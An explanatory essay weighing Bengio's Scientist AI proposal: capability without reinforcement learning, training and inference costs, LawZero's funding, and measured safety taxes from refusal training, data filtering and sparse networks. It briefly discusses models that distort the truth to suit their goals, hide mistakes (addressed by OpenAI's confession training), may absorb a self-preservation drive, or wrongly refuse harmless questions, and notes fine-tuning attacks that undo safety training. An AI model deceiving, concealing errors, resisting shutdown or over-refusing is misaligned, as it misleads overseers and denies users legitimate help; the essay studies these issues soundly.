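Bengio's answer on experiments is fairly convincing. A system that gives good probabilities can also estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, a quantity known as information gain. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. An experiment whose result has a 90% chance under one theory and 10% under the other removes about 0.53 bits on average. With chances of 60% and 40%, it removes only about 0.03 bits. The scaffold can pick the more informative experiment and use the guardrail to rule out harmful ones. However, this requires an agent, and the published safety case doesn't cover one.

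That leaves learning from the results of its own actions, which consequence invariance forbids in training and which frontier developers rely on heavily.

### Learning from other agents' experience

Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI would know a lot but struggle with practical tasks, as earlier models did. Bengio replied that developers could train the system on records of what an agent did and saw, and what followed. The records could come from any agent, or from watching the world. He compared this to model-based RL, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

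There is good evidence that a model can become capable through imitation, without reinforcement learning (RL) of its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an unusually direct comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied large-scale RL, which is training by trial and error, to a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on worked solutions, mostly written by its much larger and stronger R1 model, without any RL. This simpler method produced a model that scored 72.6%.

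But R1 had itself learned to reason through RL. If Scientist AI learns from the best available agents, it depends on someone else to build the kind of agents it is meant to replace, and it would probably be hard to improve beyond their level.

Records of skilled agents also contain few examples of getting out of trouble, because these agents rarely get into the kind of trouble that a less skilled one does. When an agent that learned from these records makes an unusual mistake, it faces an unfamiliar situation and is more likely to make another. Consequence invariance allows developers to record those mistakes and include them in the next training run, but this is still trial and error, and it is slower than RL. RL repeats the cycle thousands of times in one run, while Scientist AI would have to finish training, act, and be retrained. Bengio accepts that it would currently need retraining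 or fine-tuning to learn from what it observes. He hopes to borrow from research on continual learning, which tries to let models keep learning after release.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Giving up RL sacrifices less capability if pretraining has already taught a model most of what it can do. RL appears to add a lot. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt at each problem.

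In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains reflect new reasoning ability. They compared open models before and after RL on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem. But when the models had up to hundreds of attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, the pretrained models caught up and generally overtook the RL versions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

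A pretrained model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL can raise that 2% to 80% without teaching the model to do anything it could never do before.

Two replies dispute the conclusion. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped RL too soon and used too few kinds of task. After more than 2,000 training steps on a wider mix of tasks, its small model solved some problems that the starting model never solved in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objected to the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the researchers counted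 only attempts whose reasoning another model judged correct, the RL versions stayed ahead of their starting models on competition mathematics however many attempts were allowed.

These results are compatible if a modest amount of RL mainly sharpens existing skills and a lot of varied RL adds new ones. That would put Scientist AI at a disadvantage, because frontier developers use a lot of varied RL. The experiments also used problems with a single checkable answer, so they provide little evidence about tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of actions and has to deal with the results. Pretraining text probably has fewer good examples of those tasks.

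Even under the original finding, Scientist AI would need extra computing for every request. The Predictor is designed to judge statements, so it might be good at picking the right answer out of 256, but generating and judging that many candidates takes computing each time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a cleverer way to search. The method favours answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability as a whole, and it needs neither extra training nor an outside checker. It came close to the results of RL on several tests and beat them on some, but it used much more computing per answer. Search can therefore replace some of what RL adds, but it requires more computing during use instead of during training.

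### Turning a predictor into an agent

Richens and Everitt's work supports this step of Bengio's argument more than it supports his claims about generalisation. They also proved that, in their setting, an accurate causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions. So an agent doesn't have to learn by acting if it has a good enough model and enough time to work out what follows from it.

This has also worked in practice, in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on positions from 10 million games to predict how likely each move was to win. They turned it into a player by always choosing the move with the highest prediction. Against people in online blitz games, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The network did not learn by playing games, but it did learn from Stockfish, a leading chess engine,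 which had rated every move in advance.

Chess also offers only a few dozen legal moves at a time, so a program can get a prediction for each one. An agent with 50 sensible options at each of ten steps has about 10¹⁷ possible plans, which is too many to evaluate. It needs a way to generate a few good ones, and learning to do this well is much of what RL achieves.

The scaffold also has to query the Predictor about what would happen if this agent took an action in this situation, not how often that action has preceded success. In recorded chess games, players who give up their queen often go on to win, because strong players do it only when they have seen that it works. A beginner who copies them will lose. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor on the first kind of question, which is about interventions, but it has to answer well for every kind of action the agent might take.

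Choosing the action with the highest estimate also tends to select one that the Predictor has overestimated. If 1,000 possible actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, the action with the highest estimate will appear to have about an 82% chance. The overestimate tends to grow as the agent considers more actions. The reliability estimates that Bengio wants should help, but they would also rule out some unusual actions that would have worked, which an agent trained by RL could have discovered by trying them.

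### Intractability, hidden knowledge and caution

The Bayesian posterior might be too hard to approximate well at scale. Just 300 true-or-false statements have about 10 to the power of 90 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that their guarantees hold in the limit of enough data and computing. They leave measuring the remaining error in practice to later work.

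Ordinary language models don't reach their ideal either, so the difficulty matters only if Scientist AI gets less out of the same computing, which it might. Pretraining gives a network the correct next word every time, but nobody can give the Predictor the correct probability for a hidden statement. It has to learn this indirectly, from how well the statement helps explain something it can observe. The Explainer's samples can also miss important possibilities. If a hidden statement has a 1% chance of being true, there is an 82% chance that it comes out false in every one of 20 samples. Bengio is encouraged by how close the training is to pretraining, which he says works better than RL, but the similarity doesn't extend to hidden statements.

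Wiblin suggested that current models already represent what is true, because this helps them predict text, and then distort it to suit their goals. Bengio agreed, but said people also need a way to ask the network what it believes, which the factual form is meant to provide. That is a strong argument for honesty. But if frontier models already use the truth internally, the promised gain in capability is harder to explain, because Scientist AI's main advantage is then that it reports the truth.

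A cautious system might also answer "I don't know" too often. Bengio replied that the Predictor would always give a number, with a range showing how uncertain that number is, and that people should want this humility when safety is at stake. He's right that for many uses it doesn't make the system less useful. If the best of five options has a probability of 40%, a user can still choose it, and an overconfident system that chose the same option would be no more likely to be right.

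The system is less useful when it withholds an answer or stops. An agent that pauses for help on 2% of its steps will finish a 100-step task without interruption only 13% of the time. Some of those pauses would prevent real mistakes, but others would happen only because the Predictor hadn't trained for long enough, and customers would see them as a weakness. The paper's measure of caution doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of pause. A network that answered 50% to everything would satisfy it perfectly, because it would never be overconfident. Such a network would fail only the separate requirement to approach the posterior.

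### The experiments LawZero plans

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to measure how much capability, if any, a model loses when it is trained to be honest. In the first, researchers would use the Scientist AI objective and data format to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They would compare each one with an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download, of the same size and trained on the same data. Bengio says these models will be too small to compete with frontier models. But the comparison would isolate the effect of the training method, since nothing else would differ. It requires an open-weight model whose developer has published its training data, and many developers haven't.

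In the second, researchers would fine-tune a larger pretrained model, preferably one that hasn't been through RL, with the Scientist AI objective. They would measure honesty and capability as the fine-tuning continues. Bengio hopes that deception will fall steadily while capability stays level. The result would be much closer to something a company could use but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio and colleagues still think such experiments could provide evidence that the approach makes models safer and better at reasoning.

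LawZero has already run into a problem with measuring capability. Bengio says that most open-weight models lose points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely to the tests, so part of the score never reflected real ability and disappears when the model changes slightly. Suppose a model scores 70 before Scientist AI fine-tuning and 64 afterwards. If the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text lowers the score from 70 to 65, the new objective accounts for only one of the six lost points.

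Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary text would therefore be a useful control. It wouldn't show whether Bengio is right about the cause, because fine-tuning can also make a model lose real abilities. New test questions that no developer has seen would help to distinguish lost ability from inflated scores. If fine-tuning barely changes the score on new questions, the points lost on the old ones were probably inflated. Bengio says LawZero still has to find a way around the problem, and he is confident that it can.

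Good results would mainly support the premises about causes and checkable steps. A small Predictor could answer questions as well as its rival and still make a poor agent, so testing the other two premises would require building an agent around the Predictor and comparing that agent with one trained by RL. A result at 10 billion parameters also might not hold for a model a hundred times larger, particularly if the posterior becomes harder to approximate as questions get harder.

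LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from either kind of experiment yet. Yoshua Bengio's website lists the July 2026 theory paper, followed by op-eds and speeches. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

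## Whether it would cost no more to build and run

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as a current model, because developers would change only the objective and the format of the data, keeping the same kind of network, gradient descent and raw text. He also told 80,000 Hours that the design doesn't depend on a particular network architecture, so it can use new advances such as better memory.

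This is a good reason to expect each step of training to cost about the same. But the total cost also depends on how many steps the network needs to reach a given level of ability, which is hard to predict from the similarity of the machinery. A Predictor that needed 50% more steps would cost 50% more to train, though one that reasoned as well as Bengio hopes might need fewer steps than its rival. Nobody will know until someone trains one at a reasonable size, but it's already possible to roughly estimate what the other changes would cost.

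### Preparing the data

Models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. To read or write one token, a network uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 operations per parameter. Training on a token costs about 6, because the network also has to work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens therefore needs about 6 × *N* × *D* floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit for counting computing. (Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those *N* counts only the part in use.)

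Scientist AI adds a step called contextualization, which rewrites the text before training starts. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what, when and where, and compile the verified facts, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan.

Suppose the rewriting model is a tenth of the size of the model that will train on the text. It reads the whole corpus once and writes out a new version of the same length. Reading costs 2 × *N*/10 × *D*, and writing costs the same again, for a total of 0.4 × *N* × *D*. That is about 7% of the cost of training. The figure is only an illustration, since Bengio and colleagues haven't specified an algorithm for this step. It grows in proportion to the size of the rewriting model and the number of passes over the text:

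| Size of rewriting model, relative to the trained model | Passes | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.7% |
| One tenth | 1 | 7% |
| One tenth | 3 | 20% |
| One half | 1 | 33% |
| Equal | 1 | 67% |
| Equal | 3 | 200% |

A small model can probably attach an author and a date to a web page, but it will make more mistakes with quotations inside quotations. Developers could have a model one hundredth of the size rewrite everything and a full-sized model redo the hardest 5%, which would add about 4% to the computing.

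The cost in money may be higher than these percentages. A network can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, which tends to use chips less efficiently. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, the 7% becomes 17%. But developers can reuse the rewritten corpus. If five models train on it, the 7% falls to 1.3% per model.

Labels could cost more than the rewriting. If every 20-token sentence gained a 5-token label with its source and date, the corpus would grow by 25%, and so would the cost of training on it. Labelling each document once would avoid most of this increase, as long as the network can still match each claim to its speaker.

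People can check only a tiny sample of the results. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains about 5 trillion sentences of 20 tokens each. Checking one in a million, at 30 seconds each, would take about 42,000 hours. At $40 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model on the same text.

Data preparation takes a larger share of the computing in small experiments than in large ones, because the rewriting model may be larger than the model being trained. If a model with 100 billion parameters rewrites the text for one with 10 billion, a single pass takes almost seven times as much computing as the training. LawZero plans experiments of about this size, so the share of computing they use for data preparation may be a poor guide to the share at full scale.

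### Explaining the data during training

The new objective could add much more to the cost than the new format, because Scientist AI has to explain its records as well as predict them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an amortized proposal model, meaning that it learns during training which explanations tend to be useful and can then propose good ones quickly instead of searching from scratch for every question. Developers pay for this training before they see any savings.

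Suppose the Explainer writes one token of explanation for each token of the original record, and the network trains on both. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes 6. The total for each original token therefore rises from 6 to 14, or 2.3 times as much compute. With four such explanations per record, training takes more than six times as much. But if only one record in 20 gets an explanation, the increase is 7%.

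The published theory leaves the exact loss to be designed later, so it doesn't establish which of these cases is closest. This is a bigger gap in Bengio's cost argument than data preparation, where even a wasteful method would probably no more than triple the cost.

Scientist AI would also save money by skipping reinforcement learning (RL), which is expensive partly because the model has to write out many attempts at each task to learn from. If RL took a fifth of a rival's computing, the same amount of computing would be enough to explain nearly one token in five, under the assumptions above. Some of the saving might be lost, because Bengio wants the network to learn practical skills from records of what agents did, and if existing records don't cover a task, someone has to pay for agents to attempt it.

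### The cost of an answer

The Predictor can answer a question quickly, using the network alone, or slowly, by averaging over several of the Explainer's proposals. Bengio and colleagues call these system 1 and system 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast and slow thinking.

Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and each explanation is 1,000 tokens long. The Explainer has to write each explanation and the Predictor has to read it, so each one adds 2,000 tokens of processing. For networks of equal size, the comparison with a current model that reasons before it answers looks like this:

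| How the system answers | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 200 |
| Predictor with one explanation | 2,200 |
| Predictor with ten explanations, averaged | 20,200 |
| Current model with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 2,200 |
| Current model with 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 20,200 |

Averaging over ten explanations costs nearly ten times as much as using one, but current models already write long reasoning on hard problems, so averaging isn't necessarily more expensive than what customers pay for now. It may also be faster, because the system can write its ten explanations at the same time, while a current model writes a single chain of reasoning from beginning to end.

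The system needs more explanations when they disagree more. If an estimate based on one explanation typically differs from the overall average by 20 percentage points, the average of ten such estimates would differ from it by about 6 points. Using 40 would reduce the difference to about 3 points, so halving the error takes four times the computing.

Finding rare hazards takes many more samples. If an explanation that reveals a danger appears in 1% of samples, the system needs about 300 explanations to have a 95% chance of finding it, which means processing 600,000 tokens. The Explainer could learn to propose such explanations more often than their probability warrants, and the system could give each one less weight in the average to compensate. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the Explainer has to predict roughly which explanations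 will reveal a danger.

The guardrail adds its two questions about harm to every answer. If the Predictor answers both the fast way, they add very few tokens. If it averages over ten explanations for each, the total triples to about 60,600 tokens. A sensible scaffold would use the fast check first and the slow one only for answers the fast check couldn't clear. If one answer in 20 needed the slow check, the guardrail would add about 12% to the average token count.

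Extra running costs like these can raise the price far more than data preparation does. The model in the earlier example breaks even at 20 cents per request, half for training and half for computing each answer. Adding 7% to the training cost raises the price to 20.7 cents, while tripling the computing per answer raises it to 40 cents.

Scientist AI would also need an efficient way to write text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, judging a separate statement about each possible next token would take far too much computation. Current models get the probabilities of all next tokens from a single calculation, and Scientist AI would have to do something similar.

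An agent needs these extra queries at every step. If the scaffold uses the Predictor to compare five possible actions at each of 100 steps, it makes 500 queries before checking any action for other kinds of harm. Bengio also describes training the same network to output action probabilities directly, which would avoid many of these comparisons. But he hasn't published that design, so its running cost is even less certain than the Predictor's.

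### The price of a full-scale model

Developers rarely publish what their largest models cost to train, but the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 420,000 chip-hours and costs about $830,000. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much computing and costs about $830 million.

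The larger model is a guess at frontier scale and doesn't describe any real system. A frontier run could easily cost several times more or less, depending on the size of the model, the amount of text and the price of chips. The figure also covers only one successful run. Developers first have to train smaller models to find settings that keep working as the models grow. If they make 100 test runs, each costing a hundredth as much as the final one, the total cost doubles.

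A new objective is likely to need more of these tests than an established one, because many of the settings that companies have found over the years are for next-word prediction and might not transfer. Bengio accepts that trying out the method and scaling it up will cost money. He says that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would take billions of dollars, which fits the rough calculation once tests, failed runs and salaries are included.

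Bengio agreed with Wiblin that an equally capable second model would roughly double the computing bill, but he expects the more specialised guardrail to need less computing than that. He expects the agent version to need about as much computing, and as large a network, as the best models of the day.

### From scratch or fine-tuned

Fine-tuning an existing model would be far cheaper. Training the trillion-parameter model on another trillion tokens, a hundredth of the original amount, would cost about $8 million under the same assumptions. A developer that already owned the model could try this without much financial risk. An outside group would need a model with downloadable weights, or help from a company that keeps its weights private.

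The formal safety guarantee would no longer apply, though, because it depends on training starting from random weights. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people, and nobody has shown that dangerous networks are equally rare near that starting point.

Bengio thinks a fine-tuned model would probably be fine anyway, depending on how much fine-tuning a developer is willing to do. More fine-tuning also costs more. If 1% of the original training is enough to make a model reliably honest, the developer gets much of the benefit at almost no cost, but if it takes 50%, the saving is much smaller and the developer might prefer to pay for the guarantee.

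He proposes starting with a cheap version. He wants a research plan that can give an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero would have something useful whenever time ran out, and stronger guarantees if it had longer. The early systems probably won't meet all the conditions of the theorems, but he would keep those that add little cost, such as never training the network on the consequences of its predictions. He would compromise mainly where meeting the conditions would be expensive in large models. If fine-tuning makes models more honest without making them less capable, he hopes the results will persuade someone to pay to train a full-scale model from scratch.

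So a company that already has a frontier model could add Scientist AI fine-tuning for perhaps a few percent of what the model cost, but it wouldn't get the formal guarantee. The guarantee would require paying for a second full training run, unless the company was about to train a new model anyway and was willing to switch methods.

### LawZero's money

LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy by the April 2026 interview. Wiblin had seen a figure of about $100 million, but Bengio said the real amount was lower, or higher depending on how you count. He was negotiating with governments and expected to have hundreds of millions soon.

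Government support for LawZero developed over several months. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had announced a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". Solomon also said LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026), from the same month, describes LawZero's work as a potential area of cooperation between the two countries.

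On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CA$300 million, a little over US$200 million. The money is for hiring researchers, securing computing infrastructure and opening an office in Berlin. LawZero will also set up dedicated computing in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

Reports differ slightly on the amount. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* treats the full CA$300 million as secured, while LawZero's announcement says "up to" that amount and gives no timetable or split. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, Canada is contributing CA$150 million and Germany €100 million, or more than CA$160 million. Those contributions total just over CA$310 million, and the difference from CA$300 million may come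 from rounding or exchange rates. The safest reading is that CA$300 million is the most LawZero might receive.

Even the philanthropic money could pay for many small experiments. Ten training runs of 10-billion-parameter models at $830,000 each would cost $8.3 million, though rewriting the data could add several million more. LawZero could also afford to fine-tune a much larger model. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars is enough for a proof of concept, and these figures suggest he is right, provided that explaining the data doesn't make training many times more expensive.

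Under the assumptions above, rewriting the text for the trillion-parameter frontier model would cost about $56 million, more than LawZero had raised from donors by April. The training run would cost roughly four times the government commitment. If LawZero's staff numbered 200 and cost US$250,000 each per year, including overheads, staff costs alone would use up that commitment in a little over four years.

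Bengio said his "little nonprofit" couldn't train the agent version at the scale it needs, and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to fund it. So when he claims that Scientist AI would cost no more than a current model, he is comparing two very expensive projects. Even if he is right, the people who most want to build the safer one might not be able to pay for it.

A company that was going to train a frontier model anyway would pay only the difference in cost between the two methods, which might be a few percent if explanations turn out to be cheap. If it trained both kinds of model in case the new one failed, it would pay the full cost of both. LawZero has no existing project to replace, so it would have to raise the full amount.

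The companies could more easily afford to build Scientist AI. Wiblin put their combined spending on data centres and training at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $300 billion, a $3 billion Scientist AI would cost 1% of that.

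## What safer training has cost existing models in capability

Nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI large enough to show how much ability it would lose by being honest. But researchers have measured the penalty for several other ways of making models safer or easier to inspect, and it ranges from almost nothing to a factor of a thousand. It therefore matters a lot which of these methods Scientist AI resembles.

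*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's test score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. This attributes the whole drop to safety training, even though, as Bengio says, fine-tuning on any data can lower a model's scores. The definition also leaves out compute, so a method can have no tax and still cost far too much to use.

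### Early losses from human feedback

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A year later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI observed it in InstructGPT. People preferred its answers, but training on human feedback had made it worse at some standard tests. The researchers recovered part of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

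That remedy makes sense if the loss is a kind of forgetting. RL moves the network's parameters towards whatever people rate highly, so if nobody asks for a translation during RL, nothing in the reward protects the model's ability to translate. Continuing to train on ordinary text protects that ability but takes extra computing.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader study by Lin and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Model merging worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained. Merging combines the parameters of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after reinforcement learning, so a developer can give up a little alignment to regain some ability.

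### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Reasoning models may lose more capability from safety training, because they depend on long written reasoning that fine-tuning can disrupt. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. Huang's team fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable refusals.

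Huang and colleagues compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal, which they built, gives a short, fixed thought before each refusal. SafeChain, which another group built, gives long reasoning before the answer. Huang's team then tested each model on mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and PhD-level science (GPQA). They also asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

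| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it lower than before the model was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

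Fine-tuning on eight chips took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so each run cost no more than $4 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. This computing bill doesn't include the safety tax, which is the loss in capability.

Two other reasoning models built on the same chat model gave similar results. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points and didn't make it safer, since its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost just 1 point with SafeChain, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

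### How far the refusal results can be trusted

The losses from DirectRefusal are too large to be chance. On MATH500, correct answers fell from 458 to 244. The losses from SafeChain are less certain. The 10-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to three problems, because the test has only 30, and the one point that the DeepSeek model lost on GPQA amounts to two questions.

A more serious limitation is that Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone. A developer would normally mix in mathematics and harmless requests, for the same reason that OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified and note that DeepSeek described using a second round of RL on R1 to improve its safety and refine its reasoning at the same time. They report no control model fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning in general.

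The measure of harm is also broad. It counts a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful, though many customers would be happy to have it answered. Neither score counts harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses, and these refusals matter commercially.

The SafeChain team had reported that training on SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues dispute this. They suggest that the DeepSeek model may have lost less capability because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. The examples probably resembled what this model would have written anyway, and training on familiar text changes a network less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies a similar idea by refining the safety data to suit the model that will learn from it.

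DirectRefusal's short thoughts may have caused part of the damage by teaching the model to stop thinking. But the same paper describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. Perhaps the repetition did more damage than the length, since a model trained on the same thought thousands of times may start to use it everywhere.

Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning more directly. One method, RPSA, finds the parameters that matter most for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and then applies RL with several rewards that a program can check. Moderate difficulty helps because in RL the model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If it correctly refuses a request in all eight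 attempts, or in none, it has no difference to learn from.

These methods give some reason to think that crude training caused the 31-point loss and that models can learn to refuse without it. But the 2025 survey found that the remedies published by then still left a slight loss.

OpenAI tried another kind of honesty training in 2025. It trained a model to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the answer had broken instructions or cut corners, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. Since a confession can't lower the reward for the answer, the model gains nothing by hiding its mistakes. This should also limit any loss of capability, because the training doesn't directly change what counts as a good answer. But the same network writes both, so training it to confess could still affect its answers. Confessions also take computing: a 200-token confession after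 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer adds 10% to the model's output.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning tends to hide what a model knows without erasing it, so anyone who can download the model can often undo its safety training with a little more fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried instead to keep models from learning dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

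Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a large language model compiled from more than 15,000 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, more than 8% of the documents. Each filtered model still trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of training text.

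The two-stage filter added at most 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About 70% of that went into making the filter, mostly having the large model write the blocklist and example documents, and the rest went into running it. Both amounts depend on the text, not on the size of the model trained on it. If a model ten times larger were trained on the same text, filtering would add less than 0.1%.

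Scientist AI's contextualization would probably cost more, about 7% in one of the earlier estimates, because it has to rewrite every document, while a filter can skip most of them after a quick word search.

### What the filtered models lost

To measure dangerous knowledge safely, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and for part of the test they stopped showing the options together.

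The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on the revised questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. The strictest filter removed about two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above chance.

On four tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, and the filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. The higher averages don't show that filtering improved the models. Nearly all of the largest gain came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing biology papers shouldn't improve that skill, so the rise may come from the text that replaced them or from chance differences between training runs. If a score can move 7 points for such reasons, these tests could easily miss a real loss of 1 point. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, all four filtered models scored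 lower than the unfiltered one, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, while attackers could usually undo earlier safety methods within several hundred steps. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. A filtered model answered questions about a relevant abstract well when given the text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the network's internal response to dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. No combination of these methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

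*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar comparison for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples.

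At the chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop was a third of the original score above chance, and well outside the stated error of 0.4 points on each figure. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, while mathematics results were noisy, better at some thresholds and worse at others. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed material.

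Chen and colleagues don't report how much computing the filter added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was their best classifier on artificial test documents, but they considered it too expensive to run on all the text. They used a much smaller fine-tuned model for that and tried Sonnet as a second check. The combination slightly increased dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it. Paying for a classifier that scores better doesn't necessarily make a safer model, at least when the test documents don't resemble real web pages.

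Both studies found that a model can lose some dangerous knowledge with little effect on its other abilities. Dishonesty is harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite other groups' experiments, in which filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which are found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any text. If Bengio is right that models absorb a drive for self-preservation from human writing, deleting the worst documents probably won't remove it. This supports his proposal to change how the model learns from all its text, but nobody has measured how that would affect capability.

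### Making networks readable

A model would be easier to check for dangerous goals if people could follow its calculations. In an ordinary network, most concepts are spread over many units, and each unit takes part in many unrelated calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks in which almost all of the weights, the parameters that connect units, are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each unit then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

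Training starts with an ordinary network. After every step, a program sets all but the largest weights to zero, and it gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The part that remains is called a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

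The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the quotation has to close. Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on very long lists, because the average would become diluted. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

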